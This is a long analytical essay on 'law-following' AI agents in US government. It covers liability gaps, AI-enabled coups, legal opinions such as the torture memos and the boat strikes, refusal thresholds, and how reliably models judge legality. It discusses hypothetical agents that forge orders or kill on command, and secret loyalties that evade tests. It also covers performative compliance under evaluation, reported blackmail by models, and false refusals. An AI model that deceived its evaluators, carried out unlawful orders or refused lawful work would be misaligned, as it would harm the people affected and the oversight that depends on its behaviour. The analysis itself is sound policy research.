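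In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) criticises the proposal overall but considers this its most feasible part. Spain has "entities without legal personhood", such as investment funds and communities of flat owners, which have their own tax numbers and can hold separate assets and be sued. British authorised unit trusts are similar, and a regulator must approve each one before it operates. She suggests that an AI agent could have the same status, with a protected pot of money to pay fines and damages.

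Such a fund would make sense for a private company's agent. But a government agent's fund would contain public money, so a fine would only move money between public accounts and would hardly deter an executive who wanted the eight audits. The fund could still compensate people the agent harmed, which matters in the paper's main example.

### Why government comes first

The argument about government has four steps:

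1. Officials who break the law may face prosecution or a lawsuit, and this is one reason why they obey it.
2. An AI henchman can't go to prison or pay damages. It has a reason to obey the law only where breaking it might get its principal into trouble.
3. Suing the government or its senior officers instead often fails, because legal immunities protect them.
4. The threat of punishment afterwards therefore can't be the main restraint on government agents, so developers have to build the restraint in beforehand.

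The first step is weaker than it looks. Federal officers are hard to sue, and governments usually pay the damages that courts award against their staff. The department that brings federal prosecutions answers to the president, who can also issue pardons. The best-known officials who refused orders also didn't give fear of punishment as their reason. Elliot Richardson cited his promises to the Senate, and Danielle Sassoon cited her duties as a prosecutor.

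The workshop report lists other things that restrain officials and that a merely obedient agent would lack, including concern for reputation, the unpleasantness of a congressional inquiry and "innate personal morality". Officials bring these restraints to the job, whereas an agent has only the dispositions its training gave it. Some workshop participants thought ordinary liability could deal with AI agents in private companies, but few disputed that it would deter AI agents in government less than it deters officials.

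An AI henchman is cautious about breaking the law only to the extent that its principal risks punishment. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a President Palmer in 2032 who is losing an election and orders a military team of AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents take control of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling would protect her, but the example requires only that a president might think it would. A soldier would have a duty to disobey her, but a henchman that expected her to escape prosecution would have little reason to refuse.

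### The prison warden

The paper's most detailed example takes place in a state prison. A prisoner must take a medicine every day for a month or suffer permanent damage to his eyesight. After he is rude to a guard, the warden decides to make an example of him and forges a note in which the prison doctor tells the pharmacist to stop the medicine. The prisoner's lawyer can't return his call until the next day, which is too late to prevent the damage.

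Withholding treatment in this way violates the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment. The authors assume the state has strong immunity, so the prisoner can't sue it. But he can sue the warden under section 1983, the federal law that lets people claim damages from state officials who violate their constitutional rights. The state will probably cover what the warden owes, so the prisoner is likely to receive compensation.

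Now an AI agent runs the prison and sends the same forged note. Each route to compensation closes:

- The prisoner can't sue the agent, because section 1983 applies only to a "person".
- The state has no damages to cover, because nobody owes any.
- The pharmacist and the nurses are not liable, because the note deceived them.
- The state itself is still immune.

The injury is the same, but replacing the warden with an AI has removed every remedy. The authors don't discuss the official who put the agent in charge. The prisoner could try to sue that official but would probably have to prove that the official knew of the danger and ignored it, which is difficult if nobody expected an AI warden to forge a note.

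The example supports part of the proposal. A law-following warden would not have forged the note, so the prisoner would keep his sight. But if a supposedly law-following agent forged it anyway, he would still have no one to sue, because the design requirement only reduces the chance of injury. He would also need a remedy such as a new right to sue the government or Hernandez Delgado's protected fund. Nobody ordered the AI warden to do anything. It chose unlawful means itself, so an official's refusal to follow orders would not have prevented the injury.

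### Many hands

The argument also applies to seizing power. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an elected leader who wanted to become a dictator would need help from soldiers, police and civil servants, any of whom might refuse. Ordinary workers matter too, since a takeover is worth less if they stop running the economy. A workforce of AI agents that obeyed unlawful orders would remove the need for these people's cooperation.

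Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025) that past coups needed many people's cooperation to succeed, and that advanced AI could let a very small group do without it. They describe three ways this might happen. Leaders could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to them. Someone inside an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

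Anyone planning a coup who needs other people's cooperation has to recruit them, which takes time and risks exposure. This has never made coups impossible, because plenty of soldiers and officials have been willing to join one. Law-following agents address the first of the three routes most directly. They would do less about secret loyalties, because a secretly loyal agent would probably appear to follow the law until it had to act on that loyalty.

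Law-following AI agents also wouldn't restore everything the human workforce provided. The authors describe human staff as "diverse and imperfectly loyal". Officials have different histories, so some may refuse an order even if most do not, while copies of one model are likely to give much the same answer to the same order. If the copies refuse, the executive faces something close to a general strike, and if they comply, there may be no dissenters.

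An obvious alternative is to keep AI agents out of government. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position but give reasons for doubt: agents could improve public services, officials may need AI to supervise other AI, and rival countries might use agents anyway. These are decent arguments against a general ban, but they are much weaker against a narrow one. Requiring a human to open each audit or sign each warrant, for example, would give up only a small part of the benefit.

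### Why law instead of morality

Most work on AI alignment aims to build agents that do what their principals, the people they act for, want. Such an agent will also do what a bad principal wants, so it needs some further limit. Developers could base that limit on ethics, an approach researchers call value alignment, or on law.

The authors prefer law mainly because of who makes it. AI developers are a small and unrepresentative group, and their choices can fail publicly. In early 2024, for example, Google's Gemini drew racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 after Google had tuned it to show a range of people. Elected legislatures make statutes, and courts can strike them down. Lawyers also largely agree on where to find the law and can usually say more precisely what it forbids. Courts exist to settle disputes about it, though whose reading an agent should use before a court has ruled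 is a separate difficulty.

Hernandez Delgado replies that laws can fall behind social change, favour dominant groups and conflict with one another across borders. She also thinks choosing law only postpones the problem. An agent that follows the letter of the law will look for the nearest strategy that technically complies. An agent that follows the spirit of the law has to work out what the law is for, which she argues "collapses back into value alignment".

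The worry that an agent would follow only the letter of the law is serious. If the appointee replaced the eight names with features that identify the same eight, such an agent would go ahead, because no statute mentions those features. An agent that also took into account why the features were chosen might refuse.

But asking that question doesn't require a complete moral theory. Judges routinely infer the purpose of laws from their text, history and earlier cases. They often disagree, but about a much narrower range of questions than moral philosophers do. So values return through interpretation, as Hernandez Delgado says, but they play a smaller role, and courts can correct mistakes.

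### Orders that are lawful but wrong

The larger drawback of making the law an agent's only limit is that officials also refuse lawful orders. Cyrus Vance, the US secretary of state, resigned in April 1980 over President Carter's plan to rescue American hostages in Iran by force. He thought the mission was unwise but did not claim it was illegal. An agent limited only by the law would have had no reason to object.

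The law sometimes permits terrible things. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, a decision the Court called gravely wrong in 2018. An official in 1944 could have refused on grounds of conscience, but an agent that followed the law as the courts then stated it would have helped. An executive with a loyal legislature may also be able to change a statute before giving an order, and a law-following agent would then carry out an order it would previously have refused.

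The authors acknowledge that many immoral acts are legal and that the law sometimes even compels people to act immorally. They don't want law to be an agent's only limit, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think some value alignment is "probably desirable". But every moral limit they add brings back the question of who chose it.

Some people would see the loss as an advantage. The White House complains about career staff who block lawful policies they dislike, and a law-following agent wouldn't do that. An executive who replaced officials with such agents would meet firmer resistance to crimes, if the training worked, and almost none to anything else. Some human officials go along with unlawful orders, while others slow down lawful ones and have occasionally been right to do so.

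### What developers have promised

Developers have not waited for legislators to choose between law and morality. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic writes that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters or an employee might refuse to break competition law. This applies even if the request comes from Anthropic. The company gives the same argument, that seizing power illegitimately has required the cooperation of many people.

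This is broader than law-following. Anthropic tells the model to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts or elections can still hold them accountable, and whether they are acting openly. It adds that the model's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. A Claude model could therefore object to some orders that are lawful but wrong, but it would be applying standards that a company wrote, which O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was closer to their idea in one respect, since it told the model to prefer the response least associated with illegal activity.

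The absolute prohibition in the 2026 text is also narrow, covering only help with attempts to seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its military or its economy. Eight politically motivated audits fall far short of that, so the model would have to use its judgement.

The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline models on general release. The company says it has also trained some models for specialised uses that don't fully fit the constitution, but it doesn't list them in the document. A citizen who reads the passage about the soldier therefore can't tell whether a model built for a government agency would behave that way.

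OpenAI's Model Spec comes closer to law-following as O'Keefe and colleagues describe it. They quote the February 2025 version, which says under the heading "Comply with applicable laws" that models "must not engage in illegal activity", including by taking illegal actions directly. Neither users nor businesses that build on the model can switch this rule off. By December 2025 OpenAI had added that nobody should use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, even where local law allows it, so its limits are also a mixture of legal and moral ones.

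Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. How often the models actually refuse is a matter for testing.

### Appearing to obey, and obeying too much

O'Keefe and colleagues present law as a tractable and legitimate target for alignment. Hernandez Delgado's main criticism is that their article gives no technical reason why it should be easier to train an agent to follow the law than to follow moral values. In either case, developers need the agent to learn a limit and keep to it under pressure, and they have no dependable way to ensure that. She cites experiments in which capable models blackmailed people despite explicit instructions not to, and others in which models behaved differently when they appeared to recognise a test. She fears "performative compliance", where an agent acts lawfully during evaluation and stops doing so once supervision weakens.

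I think she is right about this, and the authors concede most of it. They write that current methods can't guarantee a law-following agent, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan ask how anyone could be sure that an agent behaves the same way unwatched, or that it has no secret phrase that unlocks it. One practical advantage of law may be that examiners can more easily agree on the right answers to a legal test than to a moral one. Hernandez Delgado proposes a legal test to catch agents whose obedience depends on the setting. The proposal also includes training that makes lawful conduct part of the model's picture of itself, and continued monitoring after release.

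Performative compliance would be a particular problem in government, because an executive could use a certified agent to make unlawful orders look lawful. If the agent opened the eight audits, the appointee could defend them by saying that a system built to refuse unlawful orders had not refused this one.

An agent can also be too strict. Participants at the workshop compared law-following AI to perfect enforcement, which people tend to resent even for laws they support, such as speed limits. O'Keefe and colleagues also report a worry that an agent might learn from its training data that men commit more violent crime, and then refuse a man's request that it would have accepted from a woman. In war, soldiers might die if an autonomous weapon they relied on made a false refusal, meaning that it refused a lawful order to fire.

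The comparison with speeding doesn't fit government agents very well. A law-following agent at the IRS limits what the IRS does to taxpayers, and few taxpayers would resent the agency for keeping strictly to the Constitution. False refusals are a more serious danger, and one good reason to limit the core to laws whose central cases are fairly clear.

Some participants preferred a more flexible design, based on the duties that trustees and company directors owe to the people they serve. An agent might have to balance duties to several parties, including the public or even "the Constitution". Such an agent could refuse some orders that are lawful but wrong. But it would have to decide when the public's interest outweighs the instructions of an elected government, and whoever trained it would strongly influence that decision.

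## Who decides whether an order is lawful?

Suppose the White House appointee sends the eight names to the IRS's AI agent again, this time with a memo attached. In it, a government lawyer concludes that the president may direct any audit and that section 7217, the ban on White House interference in audits, is unconstitutional. Training the agent to follow the law doesn't settle what it should do, because the appointee also claims to be following the law.

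The memorandum is invented, but government lawyers do write opinions like it. Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama Signed Off on Deadly* mentions an opinion in which the Office of Legal Counsel declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. The act requires presidents to preserve their official papers. An agent managing White House files would have to decide whether the act still counts as law.

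### Where an agent could get its view of the law

The agent could defer to the executive's own lawyers. This would probably catch many unlawful orders, because much official lawbreaking has no legal opinion behind it and agency lawyers would condemn it if asked. An IRS manager who wants to audit his ex-wife has no such opinion, and neither did the prison warden who forged the doctor's note. Deference fails when the order comes from the top with a legal opinion supporting it. The president nominates the head of the Office of Legal Counsel and can dismiss that person for unwelcome answers.

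The developer could also decide, and training already gives every model some interpretation of the law. An agent relying on that interpretation could refuse an order that government lawyers had approved. But its training wouldn't include last week's court ruling, which someone would have to supply, and the developer would have to make choices that lawyers still argue about. O'Keefe and colleagues report that one question at the Cambridge workshop on law-following AI was whether an agent should keep to the words of a law (textualism) or read them in light of the law's purpose (purposivism).

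Section 7217 shows why that choice matters. Its ban covers requests to an "officer or employee" of the IRS, so a strict textualist agent might conclude that typing eight names into software is allowed. A purposivist agent would treat the typing like the phone call. The company's staff could influence which reading the agent adopts, and so could a government that was one of the company's largest customers.

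A third option is for the agent to forecast what a court would hold. O'Keefe and colleagues find this more appealing than letting the agent rely on its own reading of the law, which might lead it to "radically unorthodox legal conclusions". Some serious scholars believe that much of the modern regulatory state is unconstitutional, and an agent that agreed with them could refuse much ordinary work. Forecasting ties the agent to an authority most people already accept. The agent could also recognize new kinds of unlawful order, including the eight audits, because the taxpayers could sue.

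The forecast needs limits so that an agent doesn't treat an order as lawful because it expects to hide the evidence or because the president might issue a pardon. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this with federal judges who have to predict how a state's highest court would rule. The judges may study that court's past decisions, but they must not take into account that one of its members takes bribes.

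A bigger difficulty is that many rules that bind the executive are never tested in court. People may not know about a secret programme, or may have no right to sue over it. The agent could predict what a court *would* hold, but it would have few rulings to go on, so its prediction would in effect be its own opinion. The executive can also gradually shift such predictions by appointing judges.

An agent could avoid most of this guesswork by refusing only what courts have already condemned. It would have refused to give the Department of Government Efficiency access to Social Security records after a court barred that access. But it would follow almost any new kind of order, and an executive could change an old order just enough to make it new. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry that one district judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every government AI agent in the country. At present,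 thousands of officials and their lawyers read a ruling, and some interpret it differently. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) similarly worries that legal doctrine could become more centralised and brittle as AI agents take on legal roles.

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that a panel of district judges, drawn at random from around the country, hear disputes about the law governing these agents instead of a single judge. Congress already sends certain election cases to three-judge panels. A panel could reject an order that the executive's lawyers had approved, and the random draw would make it hard for anyone to choose friendly judges. But federal courts decide only real disputes between parties, so a panel couldn't answer questions from an agent that was unsure whether an order was lawful.

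Congress could instead create a body to approve certain orders in advance. The nearest existing model is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and usually hears only from the government, so the government's lawyers choose what the judges see. A watchdog inside the executive branch is even easier to pressure. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025.

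### Executive Order 14215

On 18 February 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), that mostly brings independent regulators under closer White House supervision. Section 7 makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". No employee may present a contrary view as the position of the United States without permission from the president or written permission from the attorney general.

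Part of this was already normal practice, since the executive branch treated Office of Legal Counsel opinions as binding long before 2025. A government also can't sensibly argue two opposite positions in court. The order doesn't repeal the statute that protects officials who refuse to break the law, so a front-line tax official who refused to open the eight audits could still try to persuade an outside tribunal that the attorney general was wrong.

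Employees in Schedule Policy/Career instead complain to their agency's general counsel, who is also an employee under the order. If the attorney general has declared the audits lawful, it is hard to see how the general counsel could find that an employee was right to refuse them.

The order doesn't bind an AI agent directly, because it uses the definition of "employee" in section 2105 of Title 5, which covers only people the government has appointed. But the people who write the agent's system prompt are employees. They could tell the agent to treat the attorney general's opinions as the law, and their superiors could argue that the order requires them to do so.

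Congress might pass a statute requiring the opposite. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether such a statute would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, but leave the question open. The White House would presumably argue that Congress had let software overrule an elected president. Congress could reply that it has always set conditions on what agencies buy, and that a president who disagrees with the agent can still give the order to a human official. That reply is fairly strong while human officials remain, but it gets weaker as agents replace them.

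### The interrogation opinions

The best-documented example of lawyers clearing a disputed act in advance is the pair of opinions on interrogation that Jay Bybee, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel, signed on 1 August 2002.

In one opinion, Bybee interpreted the federal statute against torture, which covers acts intended to cause severe pain or suffering. He concluded that physical pain counted as severe only if it matched the pain of a serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". He also argued that Congress could not constitutionally apply the statute to wartime interrogations that the president had ordered. In the other opinion, he approved ten techniques that the CIA wanted to use on a prisoner called Abu Zubaydah. They included waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on the prisoner's face until he feels he is drowning.

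The opinion on the statute leaked in June 2004. Jack Goldsmith, the office's head during the surveillance dispute, withdrew it that month. His successor, Daniel Levin, issued a milder replacement in December, but added in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of prisoners would not change. In May 2005 the office approved waterboarding again. In January 2009, two days after his inauguration, President Obama barred officials from relying on any of these opinions.

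An agent that deferred to the office would have helped plan waterboarding from August 2002. Goldsmith's withdrawal would hardly have affected it, because he did not withdraw the opinion on the ten techniques. The agent would have stopped helping only in 2009, even though the statute's definition of torture had not changed.

An agent that interpreted the statute for itself might well have refused in 2002, and many lawyers would now agree with it. The Justice Department's ethics office later found that Bybee and the main drafter, John Yoo, had committed professional misconduct, although a senior official downgraded the finding to poor judgement in 2010. But in August 2002 the agent would have been overruling the office that settled such questions for the whole executive branch. Nobody could have known then whether the agent was reading the statute honestly or had strange opinions because it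 was badly trained.

The hardest case for law-following AI is an order that the government's lawyers have declared lawful. An agent that accepts their opinion won't refuse the order, and an agent that rejects it puts its own judgement, or its developer's, above theirs.

Human officials have sometimes refused to take part in a practice without claiming the power to decide whether it was lawful. FBI agents objected to the CIA's treatment of Abu Zubaydah, and the bureau kept its people out of such interrogations, but the CIA went ahead without them. Goldsmith's refusals had more effect because his office gave the official answer on what the law meant, and no AI agent holds a post like his.

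### The boat strikes

The more recent example is still mostly secret. *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a ruling on a request for the government's legal memorandum, gives the basic dates. On 25 July 2025 Trump authorised military force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated as terrorist organisations. On 5 August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on boats suspected of carrying drugs, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on board. The strikes began on 2 September. The Office of Legal Counsel issued its written opinion three days later.

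The government has not published that opinion. Truthout, drawing on a professional complaint against the office's head, T. Elliot Gaiser, reports that it is 49 pages long and that he signed it. Members of Congress who have read it describe a theory that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug smugglers. If so, the military could target them as enemy fighters. If not, the strikes look like killing criminal suspects without trial. By 30 September 2026 they had killed 234 people, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026). (The ACLU is one of the groups suing for the memorandum.)

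A White House official said in MS NOW's *Secret memo, public strikes* that the boat strikes fully complied with the law of armed conflict. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, replied in the same article that some of the groups aren't capable of an armed conflict with the United States. The legal scholar Marty Lederman goes further, arguing that the strikes violate the ban on assassination and the criminal laws against murder, according to a summary in Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department’s Golden Shield*.

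The "golden shield" in that title is the protection an opinion gives people who rely on it. Three government officials told The Intercept (2025) that the boat opinion was intended to shield service members from prosecution. Senior military and civilian lawyers had been asking whether the strikes would be legal. An executive with nervous staff has a reason to put its legal argument in writing, which gives a lawyer like Goldsmith a chance to refuse. An AI agent doesn't fear prison, so the executive would have less need for such an opinion, at least for the agent's sake. If the agent accepted opinions automatically, the executive would only have to obtain one.

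Secrecy is a further problem. Engelmayer held that the government had adopted the memorandum as its "working law", the rule it was applying to the strikes, but that a privilege for advice to the president might still protect it from disclosure. In October he rejected the government's attempt to avoid telling him who had seen the memorandum, and in mid-November he was still considering the privilege, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. The Justice Department is also withholding its opinion on whether Trump could accept a jet from Qatar.

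An agent without access to such an opinion would have to take someone's word that it existed and covered the order. Even with access, the agent might be unsure exactly what the opinion covered. The office's opinion on capturing the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, is a useful comparison because the government released a redacted version. The Independent's *US releases legal memo citing justifications for Maduro’s capture* reports that the opinion is dated 23 December 2025, eleven days before the raid. The lawyers wrote that officials had told them to assume as many as 200 armed guards and had assured them that there was no plan for a larger war.

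The lawyers who wrote a classified memo on the raid concluded that the president could order it without Congress. *Classified legal memo argues Trump wasn't constrained by US or international law* (Bertrand and Cohen, 2026) explains that they reached no firm conclusion about international law because they thought it did not restrict him as a matter of domestic law. They have been criticized in Just Security for relying heavily on the president's own determinations of both fact and law. An AI agent that deferred to their opinion would adopt all those assumptions too.

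The lawyers warned that a lawful decision to launch the raid would not make every use of force during it lawful. A deferring agent could therefore approve the flight to Caracas and still refuse an order to shoot a prisoner.

### How sure does the agent have to be?

Under the US military's *Manual for Courts-Martial*, soldiers may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and they disobey it at their own risk. The inference does not apply to a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* similarly requires soldiers to refuse orders to violate the law of war if the act is clearly illegal, such as firing on the shipwrecked, or if they know it is illegal.

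Suppose an AI agent receives the order for the first boat strike on 2 September. It has to choose the aircraft and send the crew the boat's position. It has read the arguments on both sides and estimates a 70% chance that the strike is unlawful.

Under a "clearly illegal" rule, the agent sends the position, because the government has a legal theory that some competent lawyers defend and no court has rejected. The military presumption is meant for this kind of disagreement. Under a "more likely than not illegal" rule, the agent refuses, because it puts the chance that the order is illegal at 70%. If the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion arrives three days later and lowers the agent's estimate to 45%, the agent will help with the next boat.

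According to Truthout, a second strike on 2 September killed two survivors of the first as they clung to the wreckage. An agent that accepted those facts would refuse to help with the second strike under either rule, because that strike almost exactly matches the manual's example. The choice of threshold matters most for the policy as a whole, which lawyers disagree about, and much less for the worst acts committed in carrying it out.

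The better threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. Let *H* be the harm from a missed refusal, in which the agent carries out an unlawful order, and *C* the harm from a false refusal, in which it refuses a lawful one. If *p* is the probability that the order is unlawful, obeying has an expected harm of *p* × *H*, and refusing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Refusing does less harm on average when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*).

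If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, the "more likely than not" rule. If a missed refusal is nine times as bad as a false refusal, the threshold falls to 10%. A threshold of 95%, one way to quantify "clearly illegal", makes sense only if a false refusal is 19 times as bad as a missed refusal.

In combat that is sometimes plausible, because a soldier who stops to argue can get others killed. It is much less plausible for a boat that the coast guard could stop, and less still for eight audits that could wait a month. The military presumption is therefore a poor fit for most office work. But with a 10% threshold, if the agent's estimates are accurate, about nine in ten of its refusals just above the threshold will be of lawful orders, and a government could reasonably decide not to accept that.

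### How well do models judge legality?

All of this assumes that the agent's 70% estimate is reliable. Models have become better at legal tests. The Cambridge workshop report notes that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a widely used set of legal reasoning tasks. But such tests consist mostly of questions with agreed answers, and there is no agreed answer on the legality of the boat strikes.

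Eric Posner and Shivam Saran's *Judge AI* (2025) came closer to real judging by giving GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Those researchers had varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. The judges responded to sympathy, while GPT-4o responded to precedent. Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a dispute about which state's law should govern a car accident. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while federal judges did so in about half of the cases.

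An agent that ignores sympathy would be harder for an appointee to persuade. But a model that sticks so closely to formal sources might also treat an Office of Legal Counsel opinion as precedent, or decide that an agent isn't an "officer or employee". Also, the researchers wrote the question and supplied the law in both experiments, whereas an agent at the IRS would get both from the appointee.

Kolt cites Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) as a counterweight to Posner and Saran. Choi tested how models interpret legal language and found that their judgements depended heavily on how he phrased the prompt and which model he used. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme gave models 500 questions based on real cases, each asking which of two parties should win. Leading models sometimes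 picked different winners when asked exactly the same question again, even with the settings that should make their answers most predictable.

Several of these models are now well out of date, and newer ones may be more consistent. These faults are still worth looking for in a government AI agent, because an appointee whose order is refused can reword it or send it again.

There is less evidence on whether a model's answer depends on who is asking. Posner and Saran varied the defendant, and Choi varied the wording, but none of these experiments compared a question from a junior clerk with the same question from the president's lawyer. An agent in a government office would often have this information. It might be right to give the lawyer's view more weight, but a model that always agreed with the most senior person would be useless as a check. Researchers could easily test this by sending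 the same order under different job titles, with and without a legal opinion attached.

### What an "all lawful uses" clause leaves open

The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. It asks AI suppliers to accept a contract term permitting "all lawful uses" of their models, which led to an open dispute with Anthropic. The term is in a sense a promise to obey the law, but it doesn't specify whose opinion of what is lawful counts. A supplier that accepts it has agreed to permit the boat strikes if they are lawful, without settling who decides whether they are.

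The phrase also sets no threshold for legal certainty. A government lawyer might read "lawful" as "not clearly illegal", while the supplier might read it as "probably legal". The clause also binds the company but doesn't change how it has trained the model, so the model might refuse a use that the contract allows.

If the two sides disagree, the government starts with an advantage. The standard disputes clause in federal contracts requires the supplier to keep working while a contracting officer decides the dispute, followed if necessary by an appeals board or a court. Some Pentagon deals for new technology use other kinds of agreement with their own terms. The contracting officer is a federal employee, so under Executive Order 14215 the attorney general's opinion on the strikes controls the first decision. An appeal can take years, during which the military may strike many more boats.

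## What if the facts stated in the order are false?

Lawyers can disagree about whether the boat strikes are lawful even when they accept the government's account of who was on board. With other powers the law is fairly clear, and whether an order is lawful depends on the facts. Section 12406 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the president take command of a state's National Guard, the part-time troops who normally answer to the governor. It applies if there is a foreign invasion, a rebellion against the federal government or a danger of either, or if the president can't enforce federal law "with the regular forces". An agent could understand this section perfectly and still help send troops unlawfully if someone falsely told it there was a rebellion.

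The appointee with the eight names could do the same by attaching an invented tip that all eight people hid income abroad. Auditing people on evidence of hidden income is ordinary tax work. Section 7217 would still bar the White House from requesting the audits, so the appointee would also have to disguise the request, perhaps as a referral from another IRS office. The agent could then apply the law correctly and still open eight unlawful audits.

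False facts deceive people too. In O'Keefe and colleagues' prison example, the pharmacist and the nurses believed the warden's forged note. But officials usually know things that aren't in the order. The pharmacist may have met the prisoner, and a tax official may recognise the eight names from the news. An agent has only its training, the order and whatever its tools let it look up, and the executive controls both the order and the tools. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to use search tools to keep up with changes in the law, and to consult lawyers in hard cases. An agent could check facts similarly, but only if somebody has connected it to a source that whoever wrote the order doesn't control.

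### 1944: the evidence for removing Japanese Americans

In 1942 the US Army removed more than 110,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast and confined them in camps. Fred Korematsu defied the order by staying in California, and a court convicted him. When his appeal reached the Supreme Court in 1944, the government had to defend the removal as a military necessity.

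General John DeWitt, who had ordered the removal, had written a report justifying it. He claimed that people on the coast had been sending illegal radio messages and signalling to enemy ships. Two Justice Department lawyers working on the case, Edward Ennis and John Burling, doubted this, and the department asked the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission, which monitored radio traffic. The FBI had no evidence for the claims, and the commission had investigated the reports and found no unlawful signals.

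The lawyers drafted a footnote telling the court that DeWitt's claims conflicted with information the department held. The War Department objected, and officials stopped printing the brief while they argued about the wording. The final version said only that the government relied on DeWitt's report for the facts set out in the brief. Only a very suspicious judge would have inferred the conflict from that sentence. Ennis and Burling protested in writing but signed the brief.

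The court upheld Korematsu's conviction by six votes to three. In his dissent, Justice Robert Jackson complained that the court was accepting DeWitt's "unsworn, self-serving statement, untested by any cross-examination". Researchers found the lawyers' memos in government files in the early 1980s, and a federal judge overturned the conviction in 1983. In 2011 the acting solicitor general, Neal Katyal, acknowledged that his wartime predecessor had not told the court that the FBI and the communications commission had discredited the radio story.

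An AI agent drafting that brief from DeWitt's report alone would have had no reason to object. If it also had the commission's findings, it would have known what Ennis and Burling knew, and it might have refused to write the weaker footnote. Ennis and Burling did better at finding the truth than an agent with only the report would have. But they may have acted on it less effectively than an agent with both sources, because they objected only internally, and the public learned about it almost forty years later.

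### 2025: the National Guard in Portland

On 28 September 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put 200 members of the Oregon National Guard under federal command and ordered them to Portland, where people had been protesting outside an immigration building since June. Trump had called the city "war ravaged" the day before. Oregon sued on the day of Hegseth's order, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Unlawful Federalization of National Guard Troops*, and the case went to Karin Immergut, a federal judge Trump had appointed.

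Immergut compared the president's description with police records, which showed that protests in the weeks before the order were mostly small and calm. On 4 October she temporarily blocked the deployment, writing that the president's determination was "simply untethered to the facts". When the administration tried to send troops from other states instead, she blocked that too.

American courts don't normally second-guess a president this closely. In *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, asked only whether the president's decision reflected a "colorable assessment of the facts and law within a range of honest judgment". A "colorable" assessment is roughly one for which there is a reasonable case. Courts defer on the facts and, to some extent, on the law. They have decent reasons to do so. A president may have secret information and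 may need to act within hours, and judges who get a security question wrong don't have to deal with the consequences.

Two of the three appeal judges applied that test on 20 October and suspended Immergut's first order. They relied on an official's declaration that the protests had forced the Federal Protective Service, which guards federal buildings, to send 115 officers to Portland, supposedly almost a quarter of its officers nationwide. The third judge thought the declaration's careful wording made it vague. Three days later, the lawyers suing the government told the court the figure was wrong.

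The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) replied in a letter on 27 October, admitting that it had overstated the number of federal agents. "We deeply regret these errors," its lawyer wrote (Rose, 2025). The next day the Ninth Circuit threw out the panel's ruling and agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The admission may not have been the reason, because the judges had already been voting on a rehearing. Immergut held a trial that week and permanently barred the deployment on 7 November.

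The administration dropped its appeal early in 2026. According to The Corvallis Advocate's *At Least One Legal Fight Over Trump’s National Guard Deployment in Portland*, Oregon and the other plaintiffs agreed on condition that Immergut's order stayed in force. By then the Supreme Court had ruled against Trump over a similar deployment in Illinois. The Court read "regular forces" to mean the standing army, so a president relying on that part of the section must show that even the army couldn't cope. Under that reading, it hardly matters whether 115 officers or half as many went to Portland.

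The latest ruling, on 23 October 2026, concerns the 4,000 Guard troops Trump sent to Los Angeles in June 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) reports that the same three judges who had allowed the deployment to continue in 2025 held it unlawful by two votes to one. The court kept the deferential test but found that the claim of a rebellion failed even that. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* explains that the dissenting judge, Mark Bennett, thought the court shouldn't have ruled because the administration wanted to drop its appeal. He didn't defend the claim of a rebellion. The ruling came ten months after the troops had left.

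Jay Bybee, who had signed the interrogation opinions in 2002, was one of the judges who pressed for the Portland rehearing. In his filing, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, he warned that there was "no greater threat to the sovereignty of the states" than federal control over their domestic affairs.

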